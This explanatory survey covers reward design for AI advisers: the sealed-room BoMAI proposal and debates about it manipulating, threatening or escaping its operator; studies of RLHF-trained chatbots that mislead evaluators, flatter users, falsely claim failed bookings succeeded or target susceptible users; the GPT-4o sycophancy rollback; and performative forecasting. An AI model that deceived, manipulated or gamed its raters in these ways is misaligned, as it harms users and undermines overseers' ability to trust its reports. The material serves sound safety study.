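There is little evidence for the memory assumption, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. For each of ten simple control tasks from a public leaderboard, they found the smallest neural network that scored above the median. Networks for larger environments tended to be wider, from 8 units for a pendulum described by 3 numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But an easier version of the walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed only 400. The theorem requires more specifically that modelling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modelling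 the room alone, and they had found no data on that.

The theorem gives no limit on how many episodes it takes before BoMAI is safe. Christiano commented that if one assumes nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime, this kind of guarantee is easier to get than Cohen suggested. A program that makes wrong predictions loses probability each time, so it can cause trouble only finitely often, but even one failure could be disastrous. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

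The forum discussion changed the mathematics. The first version penalized programs for computing time. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, and Christiano argued that the most probable program might then simulate intelligent beings who predict the operator accurately until they see a chance to take control. Cohen thought there was perhaps a one in five chance that such programs would dominate at some stage, which he considered high enough to concede the point. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2020 penalizes memory use instead and drops the earlier design's "amnesia antechamber".

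### Persuasion inside the room

The door does not stop BoMAI from influencing the operator. Cohen and colleagues say that it has an incentive to give convincing solutions, and that correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognize it. Dai expected BoMAI to manipulate the operator into entering the maximum reward if it could. He gave more than 90% odds that something like hypnosis would be the best strategy if episodes and answers were long enough. Cohen agreed that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. Dai had also objected to calling such a system "benign", and the revised paper's title uses "unambitious".

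Cohen argued that people can recover from being deceived inside the room. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can return knowing more, ask for a new one, and then use another episode to ask for the best argument against the new proposal. Dai replied that this argument would also be chosen to sound good, so they would need a counterargument, and then a reply to that. Cohen conceded that checking every branch by hand would take exponentially many episodes, but he expected operators to get better at spotting bad reasoning. He also suggested having a second person behind a partition who would watch the operator for signs of hypnosis and could end the episode.

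Another commenter argued that BoMAI will never solve a problem that is harder than manipulating its operator, but that making her harder to manipulate also makes breaking out of the room more attractive. Cohen replied that if the room is secure, BoMAI has no goals outside it that would make escape worthwhile.

BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after she leaves the room. This defense works if she knows she has been threatened, but not if she leaves with bad advice that she believes is good.

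### After the door opens

Once the operator leaves, people may act on the answer, and it can do harm that BoMAI had no incentive to cause. Dai worried that, to win high ratings, BoMAI might give the operator a worldview so persuasive that she spreads it to others, which could permanently damage humanity's prospects. Cohen thought this unlikely because nothing in the training selects for ideas that spread or do harm outside. Dai was concerned that blocking one form of manipulation after another would eventually lead to a catastrophic one, and the two did not settle the disagreement.

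A lack of incentive protects even less against ordinary bad advice. One commenter imagined BoMAI recommending large-scale wind farms, which then kill birds and let pests multiply. The reward for that answer is already fixed by then, so neither the damage nor any later correction can change it.

### Answers that only time can grade

Cohen conceded that BoMAI can't be given the task of answering a hard question truthfully, because the operator can't base the reward on whether the answer is true without leaving the room. She can reward only an answer that sounds right to her. Christiano considered this the main weakness. He thought someone who relied on such answers would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

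If a test can be done inside the room, a machine can replace the operator's judgment. Cohen gives the example of equipment that reads BoMAI's text as the recipe for a protein, makes the protein, measures how it behaves and sets the reward. For a cancer treatment, he would send in a leading researcher to ask for a proposal, which she would then test outside. If it failed, she would return better able to judge the next one. Each failed proposal would require a real trial, and BoMAI would get no direct reward for the proposal that worked.

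BoMAI may give a wrong answer even when the operator can check it, if checking means leaving the room. Dai's example is a patient who asks whether her symptoms need emergency treatment. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each reply earns 0.8, and she asks at the fourth step. If BoMAI correctly says yes, she rates the reply and rushes out, and the episode ends with a total reward of 3.2. If it says no and she believes it, she stays and the total is 8. Dai suggested giving a single reward for the whole episode, which would remove the reason to keep her in the room, and Cohen agreed that this was possible.

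The 2021 paper adds two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two systems argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. The hope is that false arguments are harder to sustain against an intelligent opponent.

The other variant has no reward from the operator at all. After the conversation, she reads a description of some event and enters the probability *p* that it will happen. BoMAI tries to maximize the expected value of

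log *p* if the event happens, and log(1 − *p*) if it does not.

If BoMAI expects the event to happen, moving the operator's prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the score from −0.69 to −0.22, and misleading her down to 0.2 lowers it to −1.61. BoMAI learns how events turn out from a log that people update later, but it predicts the log's contents as if its own answers could not affect them, so it doesn't try to make events match her predictions. Cohen had considered a similar scheme and found that it could produce unhelpful advice. With a crude scoring rule, BoMAI might tell the operator to predict that every proposed drug will fail, since most do. When asked about cancer, it might teach her economics if that would improve her predictions more. This variant still needs the sealed room, since otherwise BoMAI could raise its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

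## Chatbots trained on their readers' ratings

Nobody has built BoMAI or Christiano's Arthur, but developers have for years trained chatbots on the approval people give answers when they read them, usually with RLHF. The best-documented side effect is sycophancy, which means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion.

Developers first fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of answers. Suppose a rater prefers a plain answer to a flattering one, but the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. Under the usual formula, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of about 27%. Fitting increases that probability by raising the plain answer's score and lowering the flattering answer's score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the fitted model scores highly.

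An early study of sycophancy, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found that five assistants praised an argument more when users said they liked it, and often gave up correct answers when users questioned those answers. Sharma and colleagues traced this partly to ratings, since people and reward models sometimes rated a convincing answer that agreed with a user's misconception above one that corrected it. One reward model did so for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

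### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes answers better or only more convincing. A chatbot can earn high scores from the reward model with a quirk that people don't value, like the word "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories, but anyone who reads a few of the stories will notice it. Reading a few answers may not reveal that a chatbot has learned to make wrong ones convincing.

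In one task, the model read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The researchers could check both against a reliable standard. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, about 34 per problem.

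For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. They fitted one to people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They had too few ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose this substitute because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

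They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and asked them to judge answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program. They could see the passage and run the programs on their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
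|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

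Wrong answers became harder to spot after RLHF, though evaluators spent at least as long checking them. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Before RLHF, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One program misled an evaluator although it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

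Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every official test. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less. The arguments about the passages were often unconvincing, because a better argument did not increase the model's reward.

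### A rater without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiments. Both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the passage, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The answering model received a passage cut to about 480 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues estimated was too little to settle the answer for 86 to 88% of the questions. When they reran the original training, the model by the end chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly under these conditions, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

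They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it did not.

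Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters often work with limited information too. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues never mention this in the paper. The critics' own evidence is also partial. They corrected one of the three experiments, used no human evaluators, and found a milder problem in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The 2024 study is still evidence that a model can learn to mislead people when its training reward comes from a source that can't check the facts, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

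### Ratings from the users themselves

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' own ratings. Carroll had helped lead an earlier experiment on such training, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked with many users, and training then made the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

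The researchers tried four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy.** Users described a temptation, such as drug use, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
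- **Advice.** Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If they did, they had a good experience and often rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions through their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

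The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers saw similar changes in Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tested a mixed population. In the therapy conversations, only some users rated harmful replies highly, and a short description of each user contained clues about whether they would do so. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

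Training can teach a chatbot to give harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users rate it highly. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.9 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while the susceptible 2% do the opposite. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice earns an average of 0.884, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement earns 0.116. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can earn 0.9 from both by giving each the reply it prefers. The average rises by only 0.016, but the reward from each susceptible user rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so training on those conversations strongly favours the harmful reply.

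Paid raters are harder to target in this way. The chatbot usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. In the first, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data. The chatbot scored better on safety tests, but the harmful behaviour remained even when these examples made up 75% of the data. In the second, another language model read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filtering model was less likely to catch.

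Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. In the therapy experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores matched the original's. These tests don't include the clues that identify a susceptible user, so they are unlikely to trigger the harmful behaviour.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, so the study can't show how often real users would give such ratings. Harmful behaviour can arise without a long optimization horizon, since the chatbot replied only once in the therapy and politics conversations. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and the harm did not increase much.

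### What happens after the rating

A user whose booking failed will eventually find out that she has no ticket, but by then she has already rated the chatbot, and her discovery can't change the reward. The lie earns a good rating because she believes, when she gives it, that she will be able to travel.

Suppose the probability of a thumbs-up equals her confidence that she has a ticket. Her confidence is 0.1 if the chatbot reports the error and 0.9 if it lies. She has no ticket in either case, but that does not affect the probability of a thumbs-up. Under reading-time approval, the rater's beliefs about what will happen after the rating influence what the chatbot learns, but what actually happens does not.

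Rating answers when they are read can also work in the user's favour. Someone who knows what smoking does to the lungs will give a low rating to a chatbot that recommends it, even though any illness is decades away. Training can then discourage the advice without anyone becoming ill. This protection depends on how accurate the rater's expectations are, and the chatbot's reply can change those expectations.

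In the advice conversations, some consequences come before the last rating. The user tries a cigarette, enjoys it, and then rates what the chatbot says next. The later rating therefore reflects more than the user's approval when reading, and the pleasant experience can affect the reward. The damage to the user's health still comes too late to affect it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI found a similar problem in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. On Friday, April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

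OpenAI gave its first explanation on April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

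Adding a signal can have this effect even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If users' ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.66 to 0.50. If they have half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The order changes when users' ratings have about 43% of the weight. OpenAI did not say what weights it had used.

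OpenAI also did not say how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. The same update changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately.

OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials by measures that include thumbs ratings, which answers users prefer and how they use the product. A model that had learned to please users could therefore do well in the trial for the same reason it had done well in training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later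 called wrong.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users in a trial liked the model, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It still considered thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would make the reward depend partly on what happens after the user reads an answer.

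### Later models

Sycophancy has not disappeared since then. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 publicly available versions of models, from five families and at different stages of training, would abandon an answer when a user objected. This behavior was largely absent from base models, which have learned only to predict text, but occurred in every model with later training. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these later-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If they had been weighing the objection against their own evidence, they should have kept the firmly held answers more often.

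The later training included both imitation of example answers and training on preferences, so ratings may not be the only cause. The study also provides little direct evidence about closed products such as ChatGPT. Its results are hard to combine with those of other studies into an overall trend because researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five main approaches and noted that existing research does not examine whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

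### Helping the rater

Christiano's hypothetical rater could consult assistants and think for hours, while the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had three minutes and no assistant. Researchers have proposed several ways to help raters, such as splitting a difficult judgment into smaller ones, having an AI system write test cases and point out errors, or having two AI systems debate, as in one of the BoMAI variants. In 2024, Wen and colleagues observed that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

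They tested one tool that might have helped, a probe, which is a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a wrong answer. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had become misleading through RLHF.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from a corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, in which restoring the full passage raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. This suggests that access to the facts matters a great deal. But they restored the passage to both the answering model and the reward model, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from better ratings, or whether human raters would benefit as much.

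Some facts are available when the rater gives her score, and an assistant can look them up. Someone with access to the booking tool's records could tell the traveller at once that she had no ticket. An assistant could also check the fees in the saver's plan and warn her that the adviser had presented its best year as typical, which might lower the 0.9 she would otherwise give the overpromising answer. But the assistant can't look up next year's balance and can only help her forecast it better.

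## Forecasts scored against what happens

Outcome reward is simplest to apply when the answer is a probability that some event will happen. Once the result is known, a formula scores the forecast against it. Nobody judges the forecast, so sounding convincing doesn't raise the score, though a forecast can still score better if it changes the event.

### Why a score can reward honesty

The most common formula is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the result *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

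loss = (*p* − *y*)².

A forecast of 0.8 loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is *q*. Her expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if she reports what she believes. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event is, and her report does not affect it. If she believes 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by exaggerating to 1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster always gets her best expected score by reporting her true belief, and only by doing so. The logarithmic score in the BoMAI variant is also strictly proper.

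The argument depends on *q* staying the same whatever she reports. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

### A forecast that moves a bank

Suppose that depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will fail, and withdraw money if the forecast is high. If the published probability is *p*, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Substituting this for *q* gives an expected loss of

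0.1 + 0.6*p* − 0.6*p*².

| Published forecast | True probability | Penalty for misreporting | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

This is a self-affecting forecast, because publishing it changes the probability of the event. A forecast that remains correct after people react to it is a fixed point. The only fixed point here is 0.5, which has the highest expected loss of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest, though both are false. Announcing that the bank will certainly fail adds 0.01 to the expected loss for inaccuracy, but it leaves the bank's fate less uncertain than a forecast of 0.5 would, which reduces the loss by 0.16. Forecasts of 0 and 1 also have the same expected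 loss, although the bank has a 10% chance of failing after the first and a 90% chance after the second.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this can happen much more generally. A predictor whose forecasts influence events can be calibrated, so that half of the events it gives a 50% chance happen, and still have the highest possible loss. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the makers of a prediction machine argue over whether it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, even though they built it only to be accurate.

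### Whether a better rule would help

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied models whose use changes the data they are later tested on. They distinguished an optimal model, which has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data its own use produces, from a stable one, which has the lowest loss of any model on the data produced by the stable model's use. The two can differ, as they do for the bank. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues applied these ideas to probability forecasts and asked whether another scoring rule would make the honest forecast the best one.

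They write *f*(*p*) for the probability the event would have if the forecaster published *p*, and call a forecast honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f* is continuous, there is at least one honest forecast. If *f* always changes by less than some fixed fraction of the change in *p*, as it does for the bank, there is exactly one.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule works in every case. Given a rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a world in which that point is the only honest forecast but another forecast scores better. They start with a world where the event's probability always equals the forecast, so every forecast is honest, but some score better than others. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0, while a forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. They then move every probability slightly towards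 the chosen fixed point. This makes that point the only honest forecast but barely changes the expected scores, so another forecast still scores better. In the bank example, each probability moves 20% of the way towards 0.5, which raises the expected loss from forecasting 1 only from 0 to 0.1.

Another theorem shows that such worlds are common. If one draws *f* at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring one. The Brier loss shows why. At a fixed point, the penalty for misreporting is at its minimum, so a small change in the forecast hardly affects it. But the penalty for uncertainty changes at the rate *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*), where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of *f*. That rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the event is exactly a coin flip. In all other cases,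 the forecaster gains by shading her forecast in one direction. (The bank's fixed point is a coin flip, but there the loss is at its highest.)

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Let *L* be the most that the true probability can change per unit change in the forecast. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most

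*L* × |*p* − ½|,

which is never more than half of *L*. Weak influence limits the error without removing it. Take a second bank whose probability of failure is 0.1 + 0.2*p*. The honest forecast is 0.125, with an expected loss of 0.109. But the expected loss simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6*p*², which is lowest at zero. The forecaster says that the bank cannot fail when it has a 10% chance of failing, and this error is as large as the bound allows.

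Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, where the forecast had a randomly chosen linear influence on the outcome probabilities. In the 948 simulations that finished, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The researchers describe these simulations as toy models, so the result is little evidence of how strongly real forecasts affect real events.

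### The price of a repair

For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a proper rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast within any tolerated error. They use rules whose penalties grow exponentially with *p*. For the first bank, a rule that weights small errors in proportion to e^(80*p*) makes 0.55 the best-scoring forecast, and the true probability given that forecast is 0.54.

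But this rule penalizes a small error near 2/3 about 600,000 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2, so a model trained on it would have very little incentive to be accurate near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an employer could hardly pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy on one question and a few cents on another. They prove that under every rule with this kind of guarantee, the penalty for a given error varies exponentially. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

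Even a nearly honest forecaster may be able to choose which forecast to make true. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. The repaired rules favour either the lowest or the highest of these, regardless of the effect on depositors. Under the ordinary Brier score, predicting that a run is certain has the lowest expected loss, 0.054, and announcing that prediction makes a run about 95% likely.

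In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies forecasts on yes-or-no questions. He adds audits to the model of forecaster and user and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

### Training that settles on honest forecasts

These theorems concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when choosing its forecast, and training might not produce one. Suppose developers publish the same forecast for many similar banks, observe what share fail, train the model to predict that share, and publish again. Each round treats the last observed failure rate as fixed. If the first forecast is 0.1, the next three are 0.18, 0.244 and 0.295, and later ones approach 0.5.

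Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets come close to them if each trader is small. Which fixed point is reached then depends on accidents such as the starting point. In the newspaper example, retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. Nobody has chosen the outcome that is better for the bank, but the training also does not select the more extreme forecast because of its score.

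*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) recommends nearly the opposite. Stable models can have very high loss once their own influence is counted, so the paper proposes minimizing that loss directly. For the bank, this means publishing 0 or 1. This makes sense when the aim is a small average error, for example in a traffic model whose predictions spread drivers across the roads. A depositor who wants to rely on the published number needs a fixed point, even if the loss there is high.

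### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, also circulated as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose to keep an answer from influencing the event it is scored against. The sealed room fixes an answer's reward before anyone outside can act on the answer. Their counterfactual oracle is scored against later events outside, but is rewarded only for answers that no one sees.

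The system answers every question, and a random event then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally there is an "erasure". Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic process stores it, waits for the true result and computes the reward. If *F* is the quantity in question and *a* is the answer, then

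reward = *I* × S(*F*, *a*),

where S is a proper scoring rule and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is always 0 when there are readers. The best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it. Everitt and colleagues draw the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, with the reward attached only to the second.

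Suppose the first bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 20%. When depositors read this, the chance of failure rises to 26%, so the answer is wrong, but the oracle gets no reward for raising that chance.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error on published predictions did not, because publishing them changed the profits. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been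 correct, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

The design has other costs too:

- **Little feedback.** The oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 10,000 questions give 100 training examples, and each of those uses up an answer that somebody wanted.
- **Checkable questions only.** The automatic process has to find out what the right answer was. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to test the treatment after an erasure, without having read the answer.
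- **No second attempt.** After an erasure, people must not put the same question to another oracle. The first oracle might expect them to, and predict what would happen once they had read the second one's answer.

The safety argument also assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic process. The oracle must also be unable to tell in advance which answers people will read. Its reward for those answers is 0 whatever it says, so if it could identify them, it would have no reason to get them right.

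Whether the error after publication matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies, which tell them what will go wrong if nobody is warned so that they can prevent it. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the answers are only as good as that model.

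Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is for answers that people do read. It restricts the oracle to a short list of answers believed to be safe. For instance, the oracle might pick from a list of companies the one whose shares will do best over the next week, and get a higher reward the higher that company ranks. The oracle can still make its own answer come true if investors buy whatever it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

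### Learning from events that are over

A developer can train on events that have already happened and get much of the benefit of erasures without hiding anything. The model sees only what people knew before the event, makes a forecast, and receives its score immediately. In the notation above, *f* is constant and *L* is zero, so an honest forecast scores best.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter language model this way. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, they picked a random date while trading was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second set of runs, they added 100,000 questions that another language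 model wrote from sources such as news articles. The reward was the negative of the Brier loss.

A test on past events is misleading if the model has any hint of the results. Turtel and colleagues therefore dated every forecast in their test of 1,265 questions after the last training question had resolved. They left out questions scheduled to close after they built the test. A question about whether something will happen by the end of the year, for example, would have been included only if it had resolved early, which would give away the answer. They also used another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for headlines that revealed later events. They trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it the results.

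| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. A forecaster who always said 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. The trained model beat o1, a leading model at the time of the study, but the market was considerably better than both. In simulated trading, the trained model still made a $52 profit on $433 of bets, almost all of it on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

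### A proper score that training distorts

Using a proper scoring rule as the reward does not guarantee honest forecasts, because the training program may transform the reward before using it. GRPO, the standard way to train on groups of answers, subtracts the group's average reward and also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model produces two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so the honest forecast of 0.9 does better on average. Dividing by the spread of the scores makes the two differences the same size. Training then favours the forecast of 1, because it scores higher nine times out of ten and the margin is the same every time.

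Turtel and colleagues saw this effect. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers added penalties for both.

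In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. They proved that dividing by the spread can change which probabilities the training rewards, and that subtracting the average alone does not. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse, but a developer who checked only the model's top choice would have missed this because that choice was right about as often as before.

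### Forecasters that search

Turtel and colleagues gave their model its headlines, so it never learned to look for evidence. The system in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* also does its research before the trained model predicts. That model describes several scenarios for when an event might occur and weights each one, and the system uses them to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. *Future-as-Label* trains a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with a logarithmic score, and keeps its probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 so that one confident mistake cannot produce an unlimited penalty. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates questions from daily news and has the model write its own short answers rather than choose from a list.

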